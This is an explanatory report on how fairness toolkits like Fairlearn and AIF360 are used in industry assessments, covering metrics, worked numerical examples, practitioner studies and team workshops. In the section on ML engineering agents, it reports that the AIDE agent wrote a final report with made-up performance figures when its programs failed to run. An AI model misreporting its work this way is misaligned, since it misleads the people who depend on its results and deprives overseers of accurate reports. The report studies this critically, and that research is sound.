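# How fairness toolkits are used in industry AI assessments

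## What fairness toolkits measure and where they enter a company's assessment

A fairness toolkit is a software library that computes fairness metrics for a machine-learning model and often includes methods to reduce the gaps it finds. A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's decisions or errors across groups of people, such as men and women, or Black and white applicants. Data scientists run these libraries on models that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a place in a medical program. Two of the best known are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which began at IBM. Both are free and can compute a metric in a few lines of code. A company assessing a model must also choose which metric to use and which groups to compare, and most research on the toolkits examines these choices and whether the results change anything.

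### Two toolkits and their purpose

IBM researchers in the United States and India built AIF360 as a summer project in 2018, according to IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360*. They wanted to bring algorithms from the research literature into industrial use, and their first tutorials covered credit scoring, medical spending and gender classification of face images. In 2020 IBM handed the project to LF AI, a foundation for open-source AI software, which announced it that September as an "incubation project" (LF AI, 2020). Fairlearn started at Microsoft in May 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021.

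Both libraries work best with models that sort individuals into two classes, such as "approve" and "reject". Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), who maintain Fairlearn, write in *Fairlearn* that the library largely addresses two harms. Allocation harms arise when a system distributes opportunities or resources unequally, and quality-of-service harms when it works less well for some people than for others. Neither category includes stereotyped or demeaning output. IBM advises using its library, AIF360, only for allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes (characteristics such as sex or race on which the law restricts different treatment), according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022). Some newer tools cover other harms. In March 2025, Oracle added measures to its Guardian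 AI library that test whether a language model writes more toxic text about one group than about another (Oracle, *Release Notes*).

The package listing in piwheels' *aif360* shows no AIF360 release after April 2024, although DepScope, a service that tracks software packages, showed a code change in November 2025. DepScope also showed 219 open issues in spring 2026. By contrast, piwheels' *fairlearn* lists Fairlearn releases in October 2025 and June 2026, though the changes in Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* notes are mostly fixes and compatibility with newer versions of Python.

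### What goes in and what comes out

Both libraries support disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring a system's performance separately for each group instead of once for everyone. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what a single overall figure can hide. Of 100 test cases, 90 belong to group A and 10 to group B. A model that gets every A case right and every B case wrong has an overall accuracy of 90%, but its accuracy for group B is zero.

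Fairlearn takes three columns of equal length: the model's predictions, the true outcomes, and each person's group. Its central component, MetricFrame, splits the predictions and outcomes by group and computes a metric the user chooses, such as an error rate, for each group. The output is a table with one row per group, which the user can reduce to a single number by taking the difference or ratio between groups. Another Fairlearn function plots several candidate models by overall performance and a fairness metric, which is useful while a team is still choosing a model.

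AIF360 requires more decisions before it computes anything. The user specifies the favorable outcome (such as a loan being granted) and which value of the protected attribute is "privileged", meaning the group with a historical advantage. Some of its metrics need only the training data, so they can be computed before a model exists. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, counted more than 71 metrics in the first version. They defended the number by arguing that no single metric fits every context, so users must choose based on their knowledge of the subject. In an introduction reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the developers admit that such a large choice "may be confusing".

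Companies do not always have predictions, true outcomes and group labels. A selection rate can be calculated for each group without true outcomes, but an error rate cannot. A lender, for example, never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Group labels are often missing too. Evaluators can try to infer them from people's appearance or other observable traits, but Barocas and colleagues warn that this introduces errors and imposes labels on people without their say.

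Mitigation is a change to data, training or decision thresholds meant to reduce a measured gap. Fairlearn has methods for all three. CorrelationRemover transforms the input features so that they no longer correlate with group membership. ExponentiatedGradient trains the model under a constraint, such as a limit on the difference in false negative rates. ThresholdOptimizer keeps the trained model unchanged and finds a separate cut-off score for each group. Separate cut-offs require no retraining, but the system must know every applicant's group and treat equal scores differently, which is a problem where the law restricts this.

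These methods can greatly improve the chosen metric. In a white paper on Fairlearn in financial services, written with the consulting firm EY, Microsoft (2020) reported that mitigation cut a disparity from 8 percentage points to 1 with no statistically significant effect on the lender's costs. This result shows how far an algorithm can close a gap on a given dataset. It does not show whether a lender then replaces its current model, which is harder to document. Microsoft added that toolkits are valuable only within a wider risk management framework.

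### The metrics

For a model that selects or rejects each applicant, Ŷ = 1 means the model selects the applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant is in fact qualified, and G is the applicant's group.

The selection rate of group g is the share of the group that receives the favorable decision, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g). A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Demographic parity means that all groups have the same selection rate, so every impact ratio equals 1. Fairlearn measures departure from parity as either the highest selection rate minus the lowest or the lowest divided by the highest. The second figure is the lowest impact ratio. AIF360 divides the selection rate of the group the user labeled unprivileged by that of the group labeled privileged, so its ratio exceeds 1 if the group labeled unprivileged has the higher rate.

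Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 counts as a warning sign. The rule comes from US federal employment law, and Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* describes it as one of several statistics that can support a prima facie case of discrimination, meaning a case strong enough to need an answer. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove illegal discrimination, nor does a higher one guarantee legal safety. According to *Common fairness metrics*, the rule has no validity outside employment. Yet *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common to pick one metric, apply it to several protected attributes, and treat a ratio above 0.8 as fair under the law. The paper bases this on earlier literature and does not count how many companies do it.

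Equalized odds brings in the true outcomes. It is the condition that two rates are the same in all groups: the true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g), which is the share of qualified people whom the model selects, and the false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g), the share of unqualified people whom it selects. Two comparisons have to become one number, and the toolkits do this differently. Fairlearn computes the gap in each rate and returns the larger. AIF360 has an "average odds difference", the mean of the two gaps with their signs, so a group that is 5 points worse off on one rate and 5 points better off on the other gets a score of zero. (It offers a version with absolute values as well.)

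Precision is the share of selected people in group g who are qualified, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = g). It conditions on the decision rather than the outcome. Employers tend to care about precision because it describes the people they actually get.

Each of these measures relies on an assumption about the data. According to Fairlearn, demographic parity makes sense if the records misrepresent people or if they accurately record unjust conditions. Using equalized odds assumes that Y measures well what it stands for. If "qualified" means a rating from a past manager who was prejudiced, a model can satisfy equalized odds and still reproduce that prejudice.

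### One model, several answers

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. 500 are qualified in group A and 300 in group B. The middle columns of the table show the model's original decisions. The last column shows group B after the company selects 60 more applicants from that group, 10 qualified and 50 unqualified.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, 60 more selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 450 of 500 | 270 of 300 | 280 of 300 |
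| Unqualified applicants selected | 50 of 500 | 70 of 700 | 120 of 700 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 34% | 40% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| Precision | 90% | 79% | 70% |

At first, equalized odds holds exactly because qualified applicants have a 90% chance of being selected in either group and unqualified applicants have a 10% chance. Yet the impact ratio is 0.68, below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule, and precision is 11 points lower in group B. An analyst could use accurate figures to report the model as either fair or unfair, depending on the metric chosen.

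The conflict comes from the different shares of qualified people. If q is that share, then

selection rate = (true positive rate × q) + (false positive rate × (1 − q)).

If both groups have the same two error rates, their selection rates can match only if q, the share of people who are qualified, is also the same, or if the model selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless. The 60 extra selections raise the ratio of selection rates to 0.80 but violate equalized odds, because the false positive rates now differ by 7 points. Fairlearn would return 0.07 instead of 0.

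The company could also reach 0.80 by rejecting 75 of the 500 people it had selected from group A, which would leave 425 from group A and 340 from group B and help nobody. Computer scientists call this levelling down, and Oracle changed its mitigation method in April 2024 to avoid it. Or the company could satisfy both equalized odds and the four-fifths rule by using a worse model. With these numbers, the false positive rate would have to be at least a third of the true positive rate, for example 30% and 90%, and precision would drop to 75% in group A and 56% in group B. The impact ratio is 0.80 in all of these cases, so a reader can't tell from it which method the company used.

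The newsroom ProPublica and the company Northpointe disagreed over a tool that predicts reoffending. Bellamy and colleagues describe the dispute as fundamentally about which metric was right.

The choice of groups can matter as much as the choice of metric. Take four groups of equal size, with these selection rates:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 20% | 60% | 40% |
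| White applicants | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Both races | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The impact ratio is 1.0, or perfect parity, both for women compared with men and for Black applicants compared with white applicants. But it is 0.33 for Black women compared with Black men, and for white men compared with white women. Fairlearn computes these intersectional ratios only if the user supplies sex and race together rather than in separate runs.

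Small groups complicate this remedy. The demonstration in Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* splits 18 records into six intersections. Three of these have only two members each, and the model's recall (true positive rate) in them is 0, 1 and 0. These extreme values come from almost no data, so the maintainers urge users to print the size of every subgroup beside its metric. More subgroups also mean more comparisons, and some will fail a test by chance. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) treat verifying fairness across intersections as an unsolved problem because the groups that most need checking tend to be too small to check.

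Splitting the data into finer groups can also make a gap disappear. In 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, women had a lower acceptance rate than men overall, but only four of 85 departments showed a bias against them. The overall rate was lower because women had applied more often to competitive departments. Fairlearn lets users split the data by a "control feature", such as department or income band, before they compare groups. Its maintainers advise caution, since past discrimination may have shaped the control feature too.

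### The choices around the number

Barocas and colleagues set out eleven choices in the design of a disaggregated evaluation:

- its goal
- who designs and conducts it
- when it takes place
- which system or component it covers
- whether it happens in a laboratory or in actual use
- which groups it compares
- which other factors it accounts for
- where the data come from
- which performance metrics it uses
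- how the evaluators analyze the results
- how much they publish

A toolkit performs the calculation after people have made most of these choices, and it will run even if the choices are bad. The goal of an evaluation affects what it can show. A confirmatory evaluation is meant to yield conclusive evidence, so it needs a stated hypothesis and enough data on every group. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible problems without settling whether they exist. Barocas and colleagues judge that most of the famous evaluations are exploratory.

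The choice of test data can determine the result before anyone picks a metric. If a test set includes only people who passed an earlier stage, it cannot be used to find those whom that stage wrongly rejected. For example, a face recognition test that uses only images in which software has already detected a face leaves out everyone whose face the software missed. Presentation also affects how large a disparity appears. If a system has a false negative rate of 1% for women and 10% for non-binary people, an analyst can truthfully report either a gap of 9 percentage points or a risk ten times as high.

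Two choices that matter a great deal in a company are missing from the eleven. One is the threshold, meaning the size of gap that counts as a problem. The other is the response, meaning who does what if the gap exceeds the threshold. Barocas and colleagues do name purposes that imply a response, such as deciding whether to keep a system or finding ways to modify it. But an evaluation can be careful in all eleven respects and still go to someone with no power to delay a launch. In the first worked example, the toolkit's result would be 0.68 whether it went to that person or to the head of the product.

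A development team may assess a system on its own initiative before release, or at the request of managers or compliance staff. A customer may want an assessment before buying. A legislature can require one, as New York City has done for automated hiring tools. Journalists and academics sometimes test a system against its owner's wishes. An assessment that serves a regulator, a customer or the public is usually called a bias audit, although Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it covers procedures and documents as well as outputs.

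Outside assessors have more credibility than a system's developers, but they usually see only its outputs for the inputs they supply. Developers can examine the separate components and are better placed to fix them, but they often publish nothing. Most public evaluations therefore come from people who could not change the system.

### Ritual reporting and model change

The first outcome to explain is ritual reporting, in which a company produces fairness metrics that satisfy a requirement but could not have changed any decision about the model. The second is model change, in which a company alters, restricts or withdraws a system in response to a measured gap and documents having done so.

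Reporting is ritual when the result could not have changed the company's decision. If a bank computes an impact ratio before each release, finds 0.95 and leaves the model as it is, the report is not ritual as long as 0.70 would have stopped the release. If a software vendor computes the same ratio after signing the contract, with no threshold and nobody entitled to pull the product, the report is ritual even if the arithmetic is accurate. The two reports might look identical, so a researcher needs to know what the company had decided beforehand, who received the figure and what that person was allowed to do. Organizational researchers use a broader term, decoupling, for the separation of formal procedures from actual work.

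Model change is easier to recognize, but it is not the same as improvement. The 60 extra selections in the worked example would qualify if the company made them because of the 0.68 and left a record, even though precision in group B fell from 79% to 70%. Requiring a record also excludes some changes that toolkits are meant to prompt. If an engineer notices a gap and retrains the model without documenting it, no study that relies on documents will find the change. Some assessments fit neither definition. For example, a company that could change its model may measure a gap, weigh the tradeoffs and keep the model as it is. One can object to that decision, but the company did consider the metric in making it.

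## Studies that watched practitioners use a toolkit

Researchers have rarely watched practitioners choose a fairness metric, run it and interpret the result. Deng and colleagues describe their 2022 study as the first in which practitioners used the toolkits to carry out a task. Earlier work relied on practitioners' recollections or on their reactions to results that researchers had prepared. Watching is useful because people don't always work the way they say they would, and the 2022 study contains a clear example.

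### Eleven practitioners and a tutoring model

Deng and colleagues sought people who had faced fairness problems in their own jobs but had never used a toolkit. Forty-one people responded and eleven completed the study. Eight of the eleven worked for organizations with at least 5,000 employees, in fields such as finance, retail, oil and gas, and the public sector. On average, they had three years' experience with machine learning.

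Participants first built a model, alone and in their own time, to help teachers decide which students needed extra tutoring. They worked from records of about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools, which included grades, sex, address and parents' jobs. Then, in an hour-long interview, they spent about 30 minutes exploring Fairlearn and AIF360, chose one, and tried to assess and improve their model with it. They thought aloud as they worked.

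Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and one called it the first thing to check. Others drew on their own lives. A former teacher worried about the columns for parents' jobs, because teachers may think differently of a child whose parents are well educated. Seven of the nine then tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring features such as sex. (The paper's lists of participants don't quite match, so one of the seven may not belong to the nine.)

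Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness". It often fails because other columns can carry the same information. In a segregated city, for example, postcodes can serve as a proxy for race in a lender's model that has no race column. None of the seven considered whether a neutral-looking feature might stand in for a sensitive one. Deng and colleagues warn that removing the sensitive feature can even widen a disparity. Removal can also end the assessment, because a toolkit cannot compare groups without data on who belongs to them. Fairlearn lets a user leave sex out of the training data and still supply it for the evaluation, but someone who believes the removal has solved the problem has little reason to supply it.

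The toolkits also changed the problem that people set out to solve. Seven participants began with regression, where the model predicts a number such as a grade. They then noticed that both toolkits support classification better, where the model sorts people into classes such as "needs tutoring" and "doesn't". Five of the seven switched to classification. One of them adopted the type of model in Fairlearn's example notebook because this made the example easier to follow. Only two of the eleven participants objected that a tool should not determine the type of model.

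The switch introduces a new decision about who gets help. Suppose a model predicts grades of 8, 9, 11 and 12 for four students in group A, and 9, 9, 9 and 13 for four students in group B. The average is 10 in both groups. If the school tutors everyone below 10, two students in group A and three in group B get tutoring. If it tutors everyone below 9, one student in group A does and nobody in group B. The gap between the groups reverses even though the predictions are the same. A school with few tutors would eventually have to choose a cutoff, but the problem is that these participants would have chosen it early, to suit the software.

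While exploring the data, participants said they would want to talk to education experts, lawyers and the people who had collected the records. When they started writing code, most copied it straight from the tutorials and documentation. Only one, a data scientist in retail, tried to reason through what a particular metric or sensitive feature would imply. The copied lines included the choice of metric, which the makers of AIF360 say users must base on their knowledge of the subject, so copying was riskier here than it usually is in programming. The participants may have hurried because the session was short, but when the researchers asked, they said they would do the same at work.

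### The companion survey

Deng and colleagues also ran an anonymous online survey of practitioners to see how widely the interview findings held. Of the 71 people who started it, 56 finished at least one section and 21 finished the whole survey. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

| Question | Number who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does your organization have a defined process for fairness? | 31 | 5 yes, 15 no, 11 not sure |
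| Would you look for the fastest available solution to a fairness issue? | 24 | 14 agreed |
| Does stakeholder demand matter when you decide whether to test for fairness? | 24 | 22 called it important |
| Why would you explore a toolkit? | 39 | 32 to learn concepts and terms, 27 to learn the usual process |
| Which experts would you involve? | 27 | 21 legal and regulatory, 20 business, 14 reputational risk |

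The researchers advertised the survey to their own contacts and in online communities for machine learning and fairness, so the respondents probably cared about the subject more than most of their colleagues. If so, even 5 in 31 may be too high a figure for companies in general. The questions about the workplace came last, after many people had dropped out. Eleven respondents said their organization would provide enough time and resources for a fairness concern, and 10 said it would not.

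The near-unanimous answer on stakeholder demand is ambiguous evidence about ritual reporting, because "stakeholder demand" covers different kinds of requests. One respondent would act if superiors raised a concern. Another wanted the toolkit to produce scorecards for customers and investors. A superior who asks for a metric may be ready to delay a launch over it, while an investor may only want to see that a scorecard exists.

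The large number of people who wanted to learn from toolkits is consistent with how toolkits are used in public code. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, a 2025 study of 204 GitHub repositories that use fairness libraries, found that many of the repositories belonged to people who were learning about the libraries, and it recommends better tutorials for this reason. Companies keep most of their code private, so public repositories can't show how often firms run a toolkit on a live product. They do suggest that a toolkit's popularity is a poor measure of its use in assessments.

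### Before and after a tutorial

Deng and colleagues observed only newcomers, each of them once, so they could not tell whether a toolkit had improved anyone's work. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) included a comparison in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, for which they interviewed 30 practitioners from industry and research between April and June 2022. Twenty already had experience with a toolkit (eleven with Fairlearn and nine with AIF360) and did one task. The other ten, who had no practical experience with fairness methods, did one task, took a tutorial on one of the two toolkits, and then did a second task.

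In the first task, a hospital wanted to predict which patients would return within 30 days. In the second, an insurance company wanted to predict who would make heavy use of medical services, to inform its prices. The researchers had deliberately added problems to the data, which Balayn and colleagues list in a supplement. In the hospital records, they made region correlate closely with race, so that deleting the race column would achieve little. In the insurance records, they deleted many of the weight values, mostly for women. An analyst who dropped incomplete rows, the usual way to clean data, would therefore remove mostly women.

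Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers did not readily think about fairness. Afterwards they talked about how the model's outputs might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and began to consider mitigation, though sometimes superficially. The researchers saw no change, for better or worse, in how people thought about harms the metrics do not measure, including whether an insurer should set prices by predicted illness at all.

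The improvement is real, but its cause is uncertain. The second task came straight after the tutorial, which explained fairness metrics and mitigation methods, demonstrated them on credit data, and left time for questions. People tend to use what they have just been taught, and the second task also closely resembled the first. No group had the tutorial without the toolkit, or did a second task without the tutorial, so the gain could have come from the teaching, the practice or the toolkit.

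Balayn and colleagues also counted the participants who used the toolkit uncritically, either running every metric without considering what it meant or declaring a model satisfactory once some metric, often an arbitrary one, reached a certain value. Six of the ten newcomers to fairness work did this, as did four of the nine participants with some experience and two of the eleven with the most. Judging by the supplement's figures, the middle group had a year or less of experience and the last group two years or more. The trend is plausible, but the groups are very small. If experience made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the newcomers and the most experienced group would still arise about one time in twelve (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.08).

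According to the supplement, eleven of the 30 said they would compute all the available metrics. One would start with statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, and then "probably go down the list". Metrics can conflict, so someone who computes them all still has to decide which ones count, and can now make that decision after seeing which ones give favorable results.

How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter as much as how long they had worked on it. Half of those who knew the metrics mainly through code would look at all of them without reflecting on their meaning. All ten who had dealt with researchers or interdisciplinary teams chose metrics according to the use case. Four participants had encountered toolkits in university-style ethics courses and still did not reflect on any harm in the interview. But three people with long experience in machine learning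 and none in fairness checked the model's performance for separate groups unprompted, without knowing the term "equalized odds". These numbers don't show whether people learned care from interdisciplinary colleagues or whether careful people sought out such colleagues.

### What the researchers mean by a checkbox culture

Balayn and colleagues use "checkbox culture" to describe what happens when running a toolkit replaces thinking about fairness. The term can apply to an individual who treats a few metrics as the whole of fairness, or to a company that treats using a library as proof that it has dealt with the issue. Five participants warned that fairness metrics could become checkboxes, and one of them said, "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox".

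The evidence about individuals' habits is stronger than the evidence about companies' habits. The researchers saw twelve people take the toolkit at face value, but they know about companies only from what participants said in interviews about invented hospitals and insurers. Not everyone agreed that toolkits narrow people's thinking. One participant felt that their greatest benefit was that the large number of options shows there is no standard recipe for a fair model.

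A checkbox habit can exist without ritual reporting, and vice versa. An engineer may copy a metric without thinking even though the company would halt a release over a bad value, or choose the metric carefully even though the company would not.

Participants said their organizations often set no requirements about harms, and two explained that the decision to build a system rested mainly on whether it would save the business time or money. Very few described a clear division of responsibility, such as an ethics committee. Several did unpaid extra work, setting up training or investigating harms in their own projects. Participants often said that they could point out a problem but that whoever had requested the model had the final say on deploying it.

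Mitigation could be unwelcome too. One participant discussed methods that flip some of a model's decisions after it has made them, and asked how the public would react if a company admitted to doing this. A company might find it less embarrassing to leave a gap unreported than to disclose how it fixed it. Another participant recalled a job interview in which a manager dismissed concern for the worth of recommended music as idealistic, because the company was all about revenue. These anecdotes come from a few people, and nobody checked them with the employers, but unlike the tasks, they concern real workplaces.

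### How the display changes the choice

Even a careful practitioner has to start from the metrics a toolkit displays. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters. The researchers asked 24 people from universities and companies in the United States, all with some background in AI, to choose one of three models to flag toxic comments on a new social platform. One was a standard model. They had trained another for group fairness, so that it would perform similarly on comments mentioning different identities. They had trained the third for individual fairness, the principle that similar cases should receive similar treatment. For example, replacing "gay" with "white" in a harmless sentence should not lead the model to flag it as toxic.

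Participants saw the three models labelled A, B and C, and chose one after each new display. The table shows how many participants chose each model.

| What they had just seen | Standard model | Group-fairness model | Individual-fairness model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy on comments mentioning certain groups | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Sentences with the identity word swapped | 7 | 1 | 16 |
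| Results of their own tests | 9 | 4 | 11 |

As the display changed, the most popular model changed from the one trained for accuracy to the group-fairness model, and then to the individual-fairness model. The two fairness-trained models performed similarly. Both had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on toxic and on non-toxic comments) of about 88%. On comments mentioning minority groups, balanced accuracy differed from the overall figure by an average of 4.5 points for the individual-fairness model and 4.6 for the group-fairness model. Swapping an identity word left the classification unchanged for 74% of comments with the individual-fairness model and 72% with the group-fairness model. Yet after participants looked at four sample sentences, the number who preferred the group-fairness model fell from twelve to one.

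The study's design may have affected the size of the swing. All participants saw the displays in the same order, so an effect of the third display can't be separated from an effect of having seen two others first. Participants were also asked the same question after every page, which could have led them to think the new page should change their answer. Still, in every round after the first, at least a third of them chose something other than the most popular model, so they were not all just following that cue.

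The ten who kept the standard model after seeing the group figures all explained their choice by its success at catching toxic comments about minorities. On comments containing words such as "black" or "African American", the model caught 94% of toxic comments, but it also wrongly flagged 40% of harmless ones, more than any other model they could have chosen.

When participants could define groups themselves, they often lumped together people whom a model might treat differently. In 81% of the 62 groups they made, the words named different identities within one category, such as several religions or political views. An average over such a group can hide a problem with one of the identities. Many participants also struggled to invent tests. In more than half of the 97 custom tests of individual fairness, participants kept a sentence the researchers had supplied and changed only the identity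 words. They ranked the ready-made displays above the ones they had to fill in. Defaults influenced these participants, as they did Deng's participants, who copied tutorial code.

Designers can use this influence deliberately. In *Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows*, Li and Toxtli-Hernández gave 34 people ten minutes to build a model from mortgage data with a simplified tool. Some saw a notice whenever they selected a sensitive attribute such as race or gender, and saw charts explaining the model after training. The others saw only performance metrics. The notices changed which features people included. But a warning that discourages the use of race nudges people towards removing it from the model, a fix that seven of Deng's participants tried, so it needs a second prompt to keep the attribute for evaluation.

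In companies, the people who read fairness reports are often not data scientists. To study such readers, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard that displays four fairness metrics for a system matching candidates to vacancies. They tested it online with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Forty-two of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute they had chosen. Fourteen were wrong, and the other fourteen gave an unclear answer, usually "gender" instead of women or men.

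In a test of how the metrics and the overall score worked, the median result was 40% before the tasks and 43% after them. Neither test result predicted who would find the disadvantaged group; only the time a person spent on the task did. People who already felt familiar with fairness metrics were more confident that they understood the tool, but familiarity was at best weakly related to their test scores. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. The metrics are easy to get backwards, and the paper's discussion seems to reverse one of them. It describes a high impact ratio as a sign of unfairness, although the paper defines a ratio below 0.8 as the warning sign.

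A manager could therefore use a dashboard to identify the worst-off group and still not know what the number means or what would improve it. Identifying the group may be enough to start an inquiry, but it is a weak basis for approving a mitigation, which requires weighing one metric against another.

### How the settings may have shaped the results

Several features of these studies probably make practitioners look worse than they are. Deng's participants had about half an hour to explore two unfamiliar libraries, and people with so little time will copy code. Stakeholders who assessed a credit-rating system in *I think this is fair* (2025) took an average of 55 minutes just to match features with metrics and set a threshold for each. Deng's participants also worked alone in a field they didn't know, without the domain experts and lawyers they had asked for. They had less reason to take care,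 because nobody would be denied tutoring or readmitted to hospital as a result of their work.

Other features of these studies probably make practitioners look better than they would at work. Deng and colleagues selected people who had already run into fairness problems in their jobs. Balayn's participants were unpaid and typically joined to learn about harms or to help science, and some came through the toolkits' own chat channels. An engineer with no interest in fairness would be unlikely to volunteer two hours for this. The researchers supplied data with sex and race already recorded, which many companies lack, and Balayn's team had code ready for whatever analysis a participant proposed. Participants could also say they would do something, such as consult a doctor about the right metric, without having to find a doctor or meet a release date.

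The interviewers also influenced participants. Balayn and colleagues asked them to explain each step, especially steps that might cause harm. They saved direct questions about overlooked harms for the end, so as not to give newcomers ideas for the second task. Even so, one newcomer said that the discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had, and that they would have missed some of the harms without guidance. Another realized only through the conversation that protecting a few variables doesn't remove bias if others act as proxies. The interviews therefore make participants look more reflective than they would be at their desks. They also suggest a simple remedy, which is to have a colleague ask what a metric means in the particular case.

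The absence of an employer could bias the findings in either direction. Practitioners might take less care at work than in the laboratory because of a deadline, or more because of a regulator or a strict manager. More fundamentally, an invented task cannot end in a model change or in ritual reporting, because no real decision depends on the result and there is nobody to report it to. Balayn and colleagues themselves call for studies of practitioners' own projects.

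### When a language model does the modelling

Practitioners can now hand much of this work to an AI agent, which takes data and written instructions and produces a finished model. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026), Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter posed as a dermatologist who wanted a model to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. They gave two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, four versions of the request. The first didn't mention fairness. The second added "Be fair towards skin tone." The third named a metric, the gap in performance between light and dark skin, and the fourth also suggested methods for reducing it. They ran each agent seven times on each version.

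When AIDE was asked only to be fair, none of its seven programs computed a fairness metric or read the skin tone column. When the request named the metric, three of the seven monitored the gap and tried to reduce it. All seven did so when the request also suggested methods. When MLZero was asked only to be fair, it gave more weight to the rarer diagnosis, a step unrelated to skin tone. Even with suggested methods, only two of its seven programs reweighted the data by skin tone.

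More detailed instructions produced more fairness code but did not make the models fairer. For the darkest skin tones, many of the programs performed close to chance, and giving those images more weight in training did not help. Programs written by human experts were more accurate and fairer, and one that began with a cleaned dataset had a much smaller fairness gap. All seven of AIDE's last programs applied a mitigation method, so an assessor who checked only for that would have passed them all.

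The agents ran on OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1, which much stronger models have since replaced, so these failure rates are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The experiment involved no practitioners, and a data scientist might have caught the mistakes. But the agents' makers advertise them to people without that training, and a dermatologist who writes "be fair" leaves the choice of metric to the software. The researchers also found a fault in AIDE that stopped some programs from running. In those runs, the agent still produced a final report with made-up performance figures.

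## Workshops in which product teams planned assessments of their own systems

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) asked product teams to plan a disaggregated evaluation of a system they were building. Practitioners in the tutoring and hospital exercises, by contrast, had worked alone on systems that nobody was going to release. Thirty-three practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies took part. The researchers first interviewed a manager from each team for 30 to 60 minutes, then held two 90-minute workshops with the manager's team by video call. Seven teams completed both workshops. One was building fraud detection, and the other six worked on language products: a chatbot, text prediction, text clustering, text summaries, meeting summaries, and a tool that identifies skills in résumés.

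A researcher led each team through five decisions, adapted from a list by Barocas and colleagues: what good performance means and how to measure it, which uses to consider, which people and groups to focus on, what data to use, and how to judge whether the results are fair. Each team's workshops were two to six weeks apart, and the researchers encouraged participants to keep planning between them. Although the participants were volunteers who had already spent 90 minutes on the subject, none of the seven teams had discussed the workshop topics when they came back. Some described other fairness work under way, and the teams may have put off the planning because they knew another session was coming.

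### Inherited and invented metrics

Some teams kept the performance metric they already had, which made the choice easy. A speech recognition team, for example, can calculate the standard metric, word error rate, for each group. Reusing a metric is reasonable if it captures what goes wrong for users. But most teams had no standard metric, and some participants thought their usual ones were unsuitable for assessing fairness.

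The text-prediction team, for example, usually judged its features by how often people accepted a suggestion. Speakers of two dialects could each accept 30 of 100 suggestions, but the rejected ones might all be merely unhelpful for one group, while five were insulting for the other. Comparing acceptance rates would not reveal this difference, so the team had created new metrics for suggestion quality and for how catastrophic the failures were.

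The team that invented a metric was one of four, out of seven, that Madaio and colleagues list as having trouble agreeing on whether to assess fairness with a new metric or the usual one. These arguments often reflected deeper disagreements about the product's goals. Using existing metrics seems to be common elsewhere too. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, 11 of 26 participants reported that standard performance metrics served as a proxy for fairness, and 12 reported little or no fairness evaluation.

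### The fraud-detection team

The fraud-detection team's model flagged suspicious payments on money-transfer platforms. Three groups had a stake in it: the companies running the platforms, which were the team's customers; local government auditors, who checked the platforms' transactions for fraud; and people whose honest payments the model might flag by mistake.

The dispute began over how to measure overall performance. The side concerned with catching fraud wanted the model to be as strict as possible and the team to focus on a metric that reflected this. The business side wanted a more flexible model that would not classify almost every client as a fraudster. According to one team member, this came close to "a literal fight". The team could often satisfy both sides in such disputes, but this time it could not. Eventually it brought them together and told them to find a workable solution.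 The tension remained, but the team could continue the project.

The business side largely prevailed. The team member said they "gave in to the commercial point of view", and the technical manager explained that defining the metric was not the team's role, because "the customer defines what is the best metric". (Both accounts come from inside the team. The researchers did not interview the platforms or the auditors.)

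The conversation did not cover fairness, and the people whose payments might be flagged took no part in it. In the workshop, the team did not choose a fairness metric because it felt unable to do so without consulting its stakeholders again.

The absent people may have gained on average, because a more flexible model flags fewer honest payments. But neither side had a reason to ask how the remaining errors were distributed. A platform that looked only at the overall error rate could be satisfied with the model even if most of the mistaken flags fell on one immigrant community.

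### How groups reach the top of the list

Participants wanted to consult experts and people with relevant experience, such as non-binary people and speakers of underrepresented dialects. Their companies' usual processes reached only customers and users, and many teams consulted users only for feedback on the system. So participants suggested relying on their own experiences and identities, as some had in the tutoring exercise. One product manager recognized that this could lead a team to look for different harms from those its customers experience.

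Each team named more groups than one evaluation could cover, and the researchers asked the teams to prioritize. This part of the workshops caused the most back-and-forth.

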